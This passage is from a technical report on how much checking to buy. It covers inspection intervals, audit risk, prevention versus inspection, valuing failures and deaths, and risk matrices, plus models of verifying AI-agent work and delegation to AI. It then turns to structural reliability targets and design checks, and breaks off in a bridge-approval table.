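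False alarms again add work. If each check also rejects 10% of correct steps, the 100-step task needs five checks per step, and only 59% of correct steps pass all five. The agent then has to attempt each step about 1.8 times on average.

### How often to inspect

A drawing is either faulty or sound when checking starts, but a machine in service can develop a fault at any time, and the fault costs more the longer it stays hidden. Whoever maintains the machine therefore has to decide how long to wait between inspections.

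Take a hospital's backup generator. Hidden faults arise at a rate λ of one per 1,000 days. Each day with a generator that would not start costs an average of h = $500, which allows for the small chance that the mains supply fails that day. An inspection costs $100 and always finds the fault. If the hospital inspects every T days, it spends c/T a day on inspections. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two inspections, so it stays hidden for T/2 days on average and the hidden faults cost λhT/2 a day. The total is

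c/T + λhT/2

Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(λh))

The best inspection interval for the generator is 20 days. The hospital then spends $5 a day on inspections and loses $5 a day to hidden faults. These two amounts are always equal at the best interval. The interval does not have to be exact, since inspecting every 10 days or every 40 raises the total only from $10 to $12.50 a day.

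The formula assumes a constant fault rate, but machines wear out. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, compare schedules for a system that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. In the best schedule, the first inspection comes after about 123 time units, the second 77 later and the third 70 after that. Finding this schedule takes trial and error, but three simpler methods gave schedules that cost at most 0.5% more. One of them applies the square-root rule using the failure rate at each moment. Kaio and Osaki also allow for missed faults. By their formula, if inspections miss 20% of generator faults, they should take place about every 16 days instead of every 20.

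If the failure probability is unknown, planners can schedule checks for the worst case. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* derives a schedule that minimizes the largest possible expected cost.

Computer scientists use the same rule for long calculations. A computer can save its work at intervals, so that after an error it repeats only the work done since the last save. According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), the best interval is approximately √(2Cμ), where C is the time a save takes and μ is the average time between errors. This is the generator formula with 1/μ as the fault rate and the loss measured in computing time.

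Zhao and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents that check their work every k steps and return to the last approved point if they find an error. If each step has an error probability ε and a check takes as much work as c steps, the best k is about √(c/ε) when a check takes little work and errors are rare. The factor of 2 in the earlier formula disappears because an error now wastes the whole segment, wherever in it the error occurred.

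They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 16-step arithmetic problems, in which the model got 4.9% of steps wrong. When a check cost as much as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the intervals with the lowest total cost, among those they tried, were 4, 8 and 16 steps. The interval therefore doubled each time the cost of a check quadrupled, as their full formula had predicted. In a further test on 100 new problems, checking every 4 steps left one failure, and the total cost matched the prediction. Without checks, the model had solved 51 of 100 similar problems. A program checked each segment by recomputing it exactly, which few real tasks allow.

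The square-root rule and the logarithmic rule give very different results for a worse process. If the generator develops faults four times as often, the hospital should inspect it twice as often, every 10 days. Even then, the generator has a hidden fault 2% of the time instead of 1%. If a designer made errors four times as often, the office would add at most one check, and the drawings would end up about as reliable as any other designer's.

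The two cases differ because extra checks reduce the loss much faster for a drawing than for the generator. Each further check of a drawing removes 80% of the remaining risk, so three checks leave less than 1% of it. Inspecting the generator three times as often only cuts the time a fault stays hidden to a third. Reaching a fixed target for the generator would therefore take inspections in proportion to the fault rate, and they would cost more than they save long before that point. The target is independent of p only for repeated checks of a finished item, not for faults that keep arising.

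### The audit risk model

Auditors use a version of the logarithmic rule's arithmetic. They have to decide how many of a company's transactions to examine before approving its accounts, and they start from the equation

acceptable audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance of a serious misstatement if there were no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. In this report's terms, the product of the first two is p, detection risk is the miss probability, and acceptable audit risk is the target. The auditor sets the target, estimates p, and works out how much detection risk is tolerable.

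PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US regulator for auditors of public companies, gives a worked case. It splits detection risk between analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, and detailed tests of individual entries. The auditor will accept a 5% audit risk and puts inherent risk at its maximum of 100%. The company's controls would miss half of all serious misstatements, and the analytical procedures would miss 30% of the rest. The detailed tests may then miss

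0.05 / (1.00 × 0.50 × 0.30) = 33%

If the controls and analytical procedures caught no misstatements, the detailed tests could be allowed to miss only 5%. If the controls missed just 10% of misstatements, the first three risks would already multiply to 3%, and according to the standard, the detailed test may not be necessary.

The sample size needed depends on the acceptable chance of missing a problem. Suppose a serious misstatement means that 5% of entries are wrong. A random sample of n entries then has about a 0.95^n chance of containing no wrong ones. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 entries, while reducing it to 33% takes only 22. The chance of a miss falls exponentially with sample size, as the logarithmic rule assumes.

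The standard leaves the choice of 5% to the auditor's judgement. It lists three factors to consider, which are the cost of reducing the risk (c), the effect of a misstatement on people who use the accounts (L), and the risk of a misstatement in the first place. The formula for the target would leave out the third. Under the standard, auditors should also individually examine any item for which sampling is too risky, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself.

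The PCAOB describes the model as a planning aid, "not intended to be a mathematical formula" covering every factor. Every input depends on the auditor's judgement. Multiplying the inputs also treats the risks as independent, but a dishonest finance director could defeat the controls and the analytical procedures together. Setting inherent risk at 100%, as in the worked case, overstates p and leads to more testing than necessary, but this does less harm than testing too little.

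### Building quality in

Deming thought that factories relied far too much on checking. The third of his 14 points for managers, in the Deming Institute's version, begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and tells them to build quality into the product instead. Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection* describes the practice he had in mind, in which companies made their products, sorted out the defective ones, and reworked or scrapped them. Such a factory pays to make the defective product, find it, and then fix it.

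The logarithmic rule leaves out the cost of repairs, which is one reason to improve a process even if a tenfold worse one needs only one more $50 check. With 10% of drawings faulty, redrawing at $400 each adds $40 to the average cost of a drawing. If each repair cost $10,000, it would add $1,000, four times the price of all five checks.

Prevention and checking can be compared directly. Suppose the office spends x on prevention for each drawing, which lowers the failure probability to p(x), and then buys checking effort s. Without repair costs, the total is

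x + cs + p(x)·L·e^(−αs)

The total is smallest when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by the same amount in either use. Otherwise the office could move a dollar from the weaker use to the stronger one and be better off. Setting both derivatives to zero turns this condition into

−p′(x)/p(x) = α/c

The left side is the fraction by which another dollar of prevention cuts p. The right side, 3.2% for the pressure vessel, is the fraction by which another dollar of checking cuts the chance of a miss. Aksu derives a similar condition for systems built from several unreliable parts, where the best budget gives the same improvement in log-odds per unit of cost in every part.

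Suppose a $10,000 training course would improve the next 1,000 drawings, at a cost of $10 per drawing. The course is worth buying if it cuts the failure probability by more than about 28%. If it improved only 10 drawings, it would cost $1,000 per drawing, far more than the office would consider spending on checks. Prevention is often a one-time cost, while checking costs money for every item, so prevention makes more sense at high volume, as in Deming's factories, which made things by the million.

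Counting repairs strengthens his case, especially for processes that fail often. At p = 10% and $400 a repair, the course only has to cut the failure probability by 14%. At p = 1%, the required cut is 25%, because there are fewer repairs to avoid.

The condition does not depend on the failure cost L. As long as the checks stay independent, a higher failure cost justifies more checking but no more prevention. I would not rely heavily on this surprising result, because real checks tend to overlap and the fifth one probably removes much less than 80% of what is left. When that happens, α falls and spending should shift back towards prevention.

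 The result depends entirely on that constant 80%.

Unlike prevention, checking also cannot reduce errors introduced after the last check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a chain of AI agents in which each agent checks the work it receives and then adds its own. If each agent introduces an error 5% of the time and the checks catch 80% of inherited errors, about 6.2% of the work is faulty in the long run. Perfect checks would lower that only to 5%, because the newest step is still unchecked. Halving the rate of new errors, with the checks unchanged, would lower it to 3.1%. The model is purely theoretical, but the same limit applies to any process whose final step goes unchecked.

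Deming supported inspection in some cases. His break-even rule calls for inspecting every part when enough of them are defective, and he accepted that mistakes are inevitable but intolerable in some work, such as a bank's paperwork. Improvements also become harder to find once a factory has made the easy ones, until spending another dollar on testing does more good than spending it on the process. Baudin (2012), in *Deming’s Point 3 of 14*, observes that car makers still test every engine, even though nobody now argues against building quality in.

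## What counts as the cost of a failure

So far every formula has multiplied the failure probability by a single number, L. Suppose the design office sends out two kinds of drawing. One in ten of the first kind is faulty, and each fault costs $1,000. One in 10,000 of the second kind is faulty, and each fault costs $1,000,000. The expected loss is $100 per drawing for both, so the formulas give both the same amount of checking, but many people would check the second kind more carefully.

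### Equal expected losses

The case for treating the two alike rests on long-run averages. A firm that sends out a million drawings of each kind a year will lose about $100 million on each kind. Its losses on the second kind will vary more, typically by about 10% from year to year, but they average out. If it pays $150 per drawing to remove the risk from the second kind, it spends $50 more per drawing than it saves on average.

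An office that sends out 1,000 of each kind every year will lose close to $100,000 a year on the first kind. It will usually lose nothing on the second, but each year it has a 9.5% chance of at least one million-dollar failure.

One reason to give that failure extra weight is *risk aversion*. A dollar matters more to someone who has few left, and economists often model this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. Under that assumption, a firm with assets of $1.25 million should pay up to about $20,000 to escape a 1% chance of losing $1 million. It should pay only $10,040 to escape a 50% chance of losing $20,000, though the expected loss is $10,000 in both cases. The best objection is that owners can spread a loss. For a firm with assets of $1 billion, the $20,000 figure falls to $10,005, and a small firm may be able to buy insurance for not much more than the expected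 loss. The argument is also weaker for deaths than for money, because a hundred deaths in one accident are not obviously worse than a hundred in separate accidents.

A failure costs more if it can't be reversed. Suppose an archive could save $10,000 a year in storage by shredding paper records that it has scanned. There is a 2% chance that the scans have serious gaps, which a year of use would reveal, and losing the missing records would cost $600,000. Shredding now has an expected loss of $12,000, so it is worth paying $10,000 to keep the paper for another year. If the archive could cheaply recover shredded paper, it would have no reason to wait. This is an ordinary expected-loss calculation, and the $600,000 already reflects irreversibility, so giving irreversibility further weight would count it twice. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die while a regulator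 re-examines a sound drug.

Finally, some losses end the enterprise. A firm with a 1% chance of bankruptcy each year has only a 61% chance of surviving 50 years, so it may not last long enough to earn the long-run average. Suppose that skipping a check saves $15,000 a year and adds a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss. Counting only that loss, skipping the check gains an average of $5,000 a year. If the loss would also close a firm whose future profits are worth $2 million, the expected loss is $30,000 a year and the firm should keep the check. The objection is again that multiplying works once L includes the future profits. Treating ruin as infinitely bad would rule out every business, because every business carries some risk of it. This objection is weaker for a catastrophe that nobody could recover from, since people may not agree on any finite figure for it.

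Irreversibility and ruin are therefore mostly reasons to estimate L properly. Risk aversion changes the rule itself, but mainly for people and firms that cannot spread their losses.

### Probability and consequence

Risk analysts have long disputed whether a product can describe a risk at all. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, preferred to call risk "probability *and* consequence", because multiplying equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. In their definition, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario sᵢ has a probability pᵢ and a damage xᵢ, and the risk is the whole set:

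R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Adding up the probabilities from the worst scenario downwards gives the chance of a loss at least as large as each xᵢ. Kaplan and Garrick call the graph of these chances the *risk curve*. Here is an invented example for one drawing of a machine part:

| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workshop scraps a batch | 2% | $10,000 | 2.11% | $200 |
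| Customers return the machines | 0.1% | $200,000 | 0.11% | $200 |
| A machine injures someone | 0.01% | $2,000,000 | 0.01% | $200 |

In the notation of the earlier sections, p is 2.11% and L is about $28,400, although none of the scenarios would cause a loss of that size. The product of p and L, $600, is the correct expected loss, but using it to value a check can misstate what the check saves. Suppose a colleague finds 95% of the faults that lead to scrapped batches and none of the others. That is 90% of all faults, so the formula pdL gives the check a value of $540, but it actually saves $190. A specialist who finds 95% of the dangerous faults and nothing else also saves $190, despite finding fewer than one in 200 of all faults. A detection probability is therefore useful with a single L only if the check is equally good at finding cheap and expensive faults.

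Kaplan and Garrick also allow for doubt about the probabilities. An analyst who is unsure how often a scenario occurs assigns a probability to each possible frequency, so the single risk curve becomes a family of curves.

Two designs' curves can cross if one design is more likely to cause a small loss and the other a large one, so neither is riskier overall. An analyst can reduce each curve to one number by weighting the losses, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this discards a great deal of information. They would rather ask whether the preferred design is worth its extra cost, and what else the money could do. Someone deciding whether to buy a $50 check still has to weight the losses somehow to reach a yes or no, but the list of scenarios at least shows what went into the weighting.

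### When a matrix gets the order wrong

Many organisations avoid the arithmetic by using a *risk matrix*, a table that assigns a priority to each combination of a probability band and a severity band. Even a very simple matrix can put two risks in the wrong order:

| | Loss up to $500,000 | Loss above $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 50% | Medium | High |
| Probability up to 50% | Low | Medium |

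A 40% chance of losing $350,000 counts as low and a 70% chance of losing $50,000 counts as medium, even though the first has the larger expected loss ($140,000 versus $35,000).

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed such errors mathematically and concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One of Cox's examples, which *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells, compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but a single ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high risk. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the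 second.

A matrix does worst when severe failures are rarer than mild ones. Ranking such risks at random can then be better than using the matrix, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. For example, the small matrix above ranks risks backwards when their probability and loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.75, as they do for both examples. Every such risk that it labels low has an expected loss of at least $125,000, and every one that it labels medium has less.

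Matrices can still help a group start a discussion or separate obviously serious risks from trivial ones. But anyone who knows enough to place a risk in the right cell can usually roughly estimate p × L. Bands also hide differences between the risks within them, which matters for the consequence classes in structural codes and the severity categories in aviation.

### Putting a price on deaths

Including deaths in L requires expressing them in money, for which economists use the *value of a statistical life*. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to reduce their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The £2 million is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not on what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

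In *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the cost to society of a workplace death at £2,264,000 for 2024/25. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and £570,000 for lost output and other financial costs.

British law requires employers to spend more on safety than the expected benefit. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer may reject a practicable safety measure only if its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the risk. Inspectors express this as a factor k, and the employer may refuse the measure only if its cost divided by its benefit is larger than k. For a check, the break-even probability falls from c/(dL) to

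c/(kdL)

HSE has no fixed formula for k, the number of times a safety measure's cost may exceed its benefit before the measure can be rejected. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. If checks are independent and each finds 80% of faults, a factor of 10 justifies one or two more checks than a factor of 1.

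HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the case of a chemical plant with a one in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Over the plant's 25-year life, and at 2003 values, the expected benefit of removing the risk is:

| Harm | Number | Value of each | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
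| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. HSE adds that such a calculation cannot justify ignoring established good practice.

There are good reasons for some margin. HSE notes that the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and underestimating a failure probability usually does more harm than overestimating it. The employer also pays for the measure while other people bear most of the risk. But £93,000 is a lot to spend to prevent an expected 0.005 deaths. It works out to £18.6 million per death, although the money would also prevent some injuries. The same sum might save more lives if spent on hospitals or road safety. This objection is weaker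 for a private company, which probably wouldn't spend the savings on hospitals, than for a publicly funded project.

The test is now under review for nuclear power. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a judgment in the UK's highest court in 2011 called it "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, and an official review in 2025 proposed asking simply what is proportionate. In March 2026, the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define gross disproportion in law for the nuclear industry, aiming to finish by the end of the year. It argued that excessive caution had raised costs without making anyone safer. As an example, it gave a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, compared with the 2.6 a year that the average person in the UK receives from all sources. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow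 walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that clarifications of how the industry should define risk were more than 90 days late.

### Should severity alone decide?

A stricter rule would ignore the probability of failure and match checking to the worst thing that could happen. This rule appeals mainly because severity is often much easier to establish than probability. Anyone can see that a burst dam would flood the town below it, but an estimate that the dam has a one in a million chance of bursting depends on a long chain of assumptions, and the people making the estimate may want the project to go ahead.

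A very small probability estimate is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in 10,000 such analyses contains a serious mistake. The chance of a mistake then matters far more than the stated figure. Garrick later wrote that the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis is that the assessments are incomplete. If nobody thought of a possible accident, the calculated probability leaves it out, however likely it is.

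Allocating checks by severity alone leaves common, moderate harms with too little checking. Suppose a firm can afford 1,000 checks at $50 each, and each check covers one unit and finds 80% of faults. Each unit of one product has a one in a million chance of a $10 million failure, and each unit of another has a 5% chance of a $20,000 failure. If the firm goes by severity, it spends all the checks on the first product, where they prevent $8,000 of expected loss. On the second they would have prevented $800,000. Kaplan and Garrick make the same point about public spending, where money for a small improvement in one kind of safety might buy a much larger one in cars or drinking water. A severity rule taken literally also gives little guidance, because almost any activity could end in a death.

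The firm can include its doubt about p in the calculation, which lets it take a poorly understood catastrophe seriously without ignoring the common failure. If there is a 10% chance that the first product's failure probability is one in 1,000, the average probability is about one in 10,000. The expected loss then rises from $10 to about $1,009 per item, so the two products deserve roughly equal attention.

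Kaplan and Garrick treat unforeseen accidents similarly, by adding an "other" scenario to the list and estimating its frequency from the fact that it has not happened yet. For example, if 1,000 years of plant operation have produced no unlisted accident, and all frequencies seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimate is about one in 1,000 per year. That is far higher than the one in a billion an analyst might calculate for the listed scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick also point out that an incomplete analysis is not by itself a reason to choose one option over another, since the analysis of every alternative is incomplete too.

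Severity alone is a sensible guide to checking when there is almost no information about the failure probability, p. Once there is even a rough estimate of its range, ignoring p is likely to put the checks in the wrong place.

### Whose cost counts

The person who decides how much to check rarely bears the whole loss. By HSE's figures, £2,012,000 of the £2,264,000 cost of a workplace death falls on the victim and family. The government bears £140,900, and the employer bears £111,200, about 5% of the total. An employer that counted only its own costs would use a break-even probability about 20 times too high. Bankruptcy has a similar effect, because a firm that cannot pay for a disaster loses no more than it owns. Regulation, liability and compulsory insurance can bring the decision-maker's loss closer to society's.

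The same gap can open between an employer and a worker. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system, and who then chooses how much effort, s, to put into checking the output. After finding an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. Each party's payoff is

b × P − ℓ × (1 − P) − ξ × effort cost

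where P is the chance that the task succeeds, b the benefit of success, ℓ the loss from failure, and ξ the share of the worker's effort cost that the party counts. In their example the AI system gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%, and the stakes are:

| | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of success, b | 8 | 14 |
| Loss from failure, ℓ | 6 | 12 |
| Share of effort cost counted, ξ | 1 | 0.3 |

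Checking costs s, a value from 0 to 1, and finds an error with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's checking skill. Doing the task by hand costs the worker w, which ranges from 0 for the fastest worker to 5 for the slowest.

The worker gets 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1 from delegating without checking and 4.5 − w from working by hand, so a worker with no checking skill delegates whenever w is above 1.4. The employer gets 4.9 from unchecked delegation and at least 6 from hand work, so it always prefers hand work to unchecked delegation.

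A worker who delegates gains K = 0.35 × (10.5 − w) from finding an error for certain, allowing for the chance that there is none. Setting the marginal benefit of checking equal to its marginal cost gives the best effort for the worker:

s = (√(2αK) − 1)/(2α)

or zero if 2αK is below 1, and never more than 1. For a worker with w = 2, the results are:

| Checking skill, α | Worker's checking effort | Tasks done correctly | Employer's payoff |
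|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 65% | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 67% | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 76% | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 80% | 8.6 |
| No AI | – | 75% | 6.9 |

Once any of these workers delegates, the employer wants a checking effort of 1. They all check less than that, because the whole burden of checking falls on them and they lose less from a failure than the employer does. When workers have little checking skill, the arrival of AI makes the employer worse off, even though nobody has made a mistake or misjudged the system.

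In this version of the model, checking effort changes smoothly with skill. It rises from zero, then falls slightly because a very skilled checker needs less effort to find most errors. The decision to delegate is abrupt. A fast worker with w = 1 does every task by hand until checking skill reaches 0.352, then delegates every task and checks with an effort of 0.75. At that point the employer's payoff drops from 7.2 to 7.0, so a slight improvement in checking skill makes the employer worse off. A worker with almost no checking skill switches from hand work to unchecked delegation as w passes 1.4, and the employer's payoff falls from about 7.1 to 4.9.

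Abrupt jumps between checked and unchecked delegation occur only under a further assumption, such as that a brief check finds almost nothing. In one variant, the chance of finding an error is 1 − e^(−αs²), which rises very slowly at first. A worker with w = 2 then does no checking if α is below about 0.41 and checks with full effort if it is above. Two workers with nearly the same skill, on either side of that threshold, would get 65% and 74% of tasks right.

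Better AI can make the problem worse. If the system's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker with w = 1 and a checking skill of 0.1 switches from doing the work by hand to delegating it without checking, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

Huang and colleagues chose these parameters to make the effects visible, so the numbers don't predict how often the effects occur. They also fitted the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases without AI and in 15 with it, and took about a third less time with AI. That fits a worker giving up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

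An employer could respond by giving the worker a larger share of the stakes. With the employer's b and ℓ, a worker with w = 2 would return to hand work if their checking skill were 0.1, and would check with full effort if it were 0.5. But the employer would have to fund this incentive, and Huang and colleagues find that transferring a fixed part of the employer's benefit to the worker helps with some workers and backfires with others. Paying directly for checking effort reduces the range of workers for whom AI does harm, but only if the employer can observe that effort.

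## Structural engineering: reliability targets and independent design checks

Structural engineers publish targets of the kind that c/(αL) describes. They make a bridge or building strong enough that ordinary variation in loads and materials is very unlikely to bring it down. They rely mainly on checking to deal with *gross errors*, which are human mistakes such as leaving out a load or building from the wrong drawing.

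### The reliability index

Suppose beams of a certain type can carry 460 kilonewtons (kN) on average, with a standard deviation of 40 kN. The heaviest load in a year averages 250 kN, with a standard deviation of 30 kN. The average margin of strength over load is then 210 kN. If strength and load vary independently, the margin has a standard deviation of √(40² + 30²), or 50 kN, so a beam fails only when its margin is 4.2 standard deviations below average. That number is the *reliability index*, β:

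β = (average strength − average load) / √(σ²(strength) + σ²(load))

If the margin follows a normal distribution, the failure probability is Φ(−β), the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below the average. A β of 4.2 means a failure probability of about one in 75,000 a year. Adding 25 kN of strength, a 5% increase, raises β to 4.7 and makes failure about ten times less likely, at about one in 770,000 a year.

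Designers seldom calculate β. Under the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, they usually multiply each load by a *partial factor*, reduce the assumed strength of the materials in a similar way, and check that the structure still holds. The usual factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the weight of a floor, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as people or snow. A beam carrying 100 kN of floor and 60 kN of people and furniture must therefore resist 225 kN. Code committees choose the factors so that a typical design reaches a target β. The main target in EN 1990, the Eurocode on which the others depend, is 3.8 over 50 years. *Safety philosophy of Eurocodes* (Calgaro, 2011) gives the corresponding failure probability as 7.2 in 100,000.

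### What the targets depend on

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of engineers, suggests yearly targets in JCSS's *Target Reliability*, part of its model code. These are the values of β for failures such as collapse, with rounded yearly failure probabilities:

| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
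| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

Farm buildings and masts, for example, have minor consequences if they fail, offices and flats have moderate ones, and hospitals and main bridges have large ones. The cost of making a structure safer affects its reliability target about as much as the consequences of failure do. A barn that is cheap to strengthen has the same target as an ordinary office block. If the office block is expensive to strengthen, its target is looser than an ordinary barn's. The designer's error rate does not affect the target, just as p does not appear in c/(αL).

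The formula applies to strength as well as to checking, with c as the cost of one more kN and α as the fraction by which it reduces the failure probability. For the beam, α is about 0.09. Suppose that each extra kN costs $100, that a collapse would cost $2 million, and that the building will stand for 50 years. Because the owner pays for the strength once but runs the risk every year, the best yearly failure probability, ignoring interest, is

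100 / (0.09 × 2,000,000 × 50)

or one in 90,000. That is close to the committee's most common target, though only because of the prices chosen here. At $1,000 per kN, the best failure probability would be roughly ten times higher.

The committee's definitions allow a rough test of how the target varies with L. The committee sorts structures by the ratio of total cost (construction plus the direct costs of failure) to construction cost. This ratio is below about 2 for minor consequences, 2 to 5 for moderate ones and 5 to 10 for large ones. At the middle of each range, a failure costs about 0.5, 2.5 and 6.5 times as much as construction. The formula then predicts that the failure probability should fall by a factor of 5 from minor to moderate consequences and by 2.6 from moderate to large. The values of β in the row for normal costs imply factors of 8 and 2.5. The fit is worse if L also includes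 rebuilding, which lowers the predicted factors to 2.3 and 2.1.

This agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because the committee derived its targets from a similar cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures. More usefully, JCSS reports that the results are compatible with statistical observations and with studies that work backwards from existing codes.

When loads or strengths are very uncertain, as in many earthquake designs, the committee recommends a lower target because reliability costs more to achieve. If the standard deviation of the beam's yearly load rises from 30 to 110 kN, reaching a β of 4.2 takes an average strength of about 740 kN instead of 460. Each extra kN then reduces the failure probability by less than 4%, so α is less than half what it was. The best failure probability rises to about one in 37,000, even though the owner still buys a much stronger beam.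 The committee's adjustment can be larger, which may be reasonable because extreme loads often have longer tails than a normal distribution. By contrast, where strengths and loads both vary by less than 10%, a higher target costs very little, and the committee recommends adopting it.

Existing structures usually get a lower reliability target because they are expensive to strengthen. Structures that will stand for less than about ten years usually get a lower target too. A part that would collapse without warning needs a higher target because nobody would have time to get out. The suggested yearly probabilities for lasting damage that endangers nobody are between 1% and 10%.

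Optimisation has had less influence on the codes themselves. Calgaro, who chaired the Eurocode committee, reports that simple economic optimisation has often produced safety factors too low to be acceptable, and attributes this to people's aversion to large risks. A more recent optimisation method would instead have raised the factor for snow from 1.5 to 2.35 and for wind to 1.94, while lowering the factor for permanent loads to 1.2. According to Formichi (2025), in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, the experts advised against such large changes because the theory was open to question, the existing factors had not performed poorly, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. That seems sensible, since decades of buildings that stayed up are better evidence than a calculation that depends heavily on the assumed probability of extreme snow loads.

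The European target also looks stricter than the committee's. A probability of 7.2 in 100,000 over 50 years averages about one in 700,000 a year, compared with one in 100,000 for an ordinary building in the table. The true gap is probably smaller, because the risks in different years are related. A beam that has survived ten winters is unlikely to be weak, so more of the risk falls in the early years.

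### Errors that the targets leave out

All these probabilities apply only to structures designed and built without serious mistakes. The committee's table excludes failures due to human error or ignorance, and the new version of EN 1990 "does not make allowance for gross human errors". The actual failure probability is therefore higher than the target, possibly much higher.

Suppose that, among every 100,000 buildings, ordinary variation would cause one collapse a year and gross errors would cause ten. Making every building strong enough to cut collapses from ordinary variation tenfold would reduce the total from 11 to 10.1. A check that finds 80% of the gross errors would reduce it to 3. Extra strength protects against small mistakes, and Calgaro notes that the partial factors cover them, but asks where the boundary between small and gross errors lies.

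Calgaro says human error combined with poor site supervision is the most frequent cause of failures during construction, but gives no percentage. In the same paper, Calgaro estimates that probably one bridge a week fails or collapses during construction somewhere in the world. If each had only a one in 100,000 chance of failing per year, 52 failures a year would require about five million bridges to be under construction at once, which is not plausible. Most of these failures must therefore have causes that the targets leave out, such as mistakes or badly planned temporary stages. The estimate is a guess, but this conclusion would hold even if it were ten times too high. A precise percentage would need careful interpretation, because an investigator can trace almost any collapse to somebody's mistake, if only the failure to foresee a load.

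Besides checking, the codes require *robustness*, which limits the damage from errors that nobody finds. JCSS's *Requirements* states that accidents and human errors should not cause damage out of proportion to the original event. Calgaro gives the example of a structure that lacks robustness because its stability depends on a single cantilever beam. If an undiscovered flaw breaks the beam, the whole structure fails, however strong the beam was meant to be. If other members could take over the beam's load, the same flaw would cause much less damage.

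### Matching the check to the consequences

The 2002 edition of EN 1990 divides structures into three consequence classes. CC1 includes barns and greenhouses, CC2 houses and offices, and CC3 grandstands and concert halls. An annex links these, through matching reliability classes, to three levels of design supervision and three of site inspection:

| Consequence class | Who checks the design | Who inspects the construction |
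|---|---|---|
| CC1 | The designer | The builders themselves |
| CC2 | Someone else, under the organisation's own procedures | The organisation, under its own procedures |
| CC3 | A different organisation | A third party |

The annex is guidance, so each country decides how far to follow it.

The second generation of the Eurocodes, which Formichi dates to 2027, adds a lower class, CC0, and a higher one, CC4. In CC0, designers may use other rules instead of the Eurocodes. A new Annex B sets separate grades for the quality of design work, design checking, the quality of construction, and site inspection, so it treats prevention and checking as separate measures. This annex too is guidance for national authorities, because countries differ in who is legally responsible for checking.

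Choosing a check by consequence class, like any rule based on severity alone, does not account for how likely an error is. Two office blocks of the same size fall into the same class even if one has a standard steel frame and the other has a shape that nobody has built before. The second is more likely to contain a design error, but a rule based on class alone would give both the same check.

### Difficulty as a substitute for failure probability

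Britain's rules for highway structures take difficulty into account. In the early 1970s, four bridges collapsed during construction, over the Yarra in Australia, at Milford Haven in Wales, at Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria. National Highways' *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* (2025) traces the present system to the inquiry that followed. The transport ministry still examined each design's criteria and methods, but not the calculations, and began to require a certificate that someone independent had checked the design and its calculations. For all but minor structures, it also introduced an *approval in principle*, in which the parties agree on the bridge type, materials and methods of analysis before detailed design starts.

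CG 300 sorts structures into four categories, which determine who must check the design. The limits for ordinary bridges are:

| Category | Bridges | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
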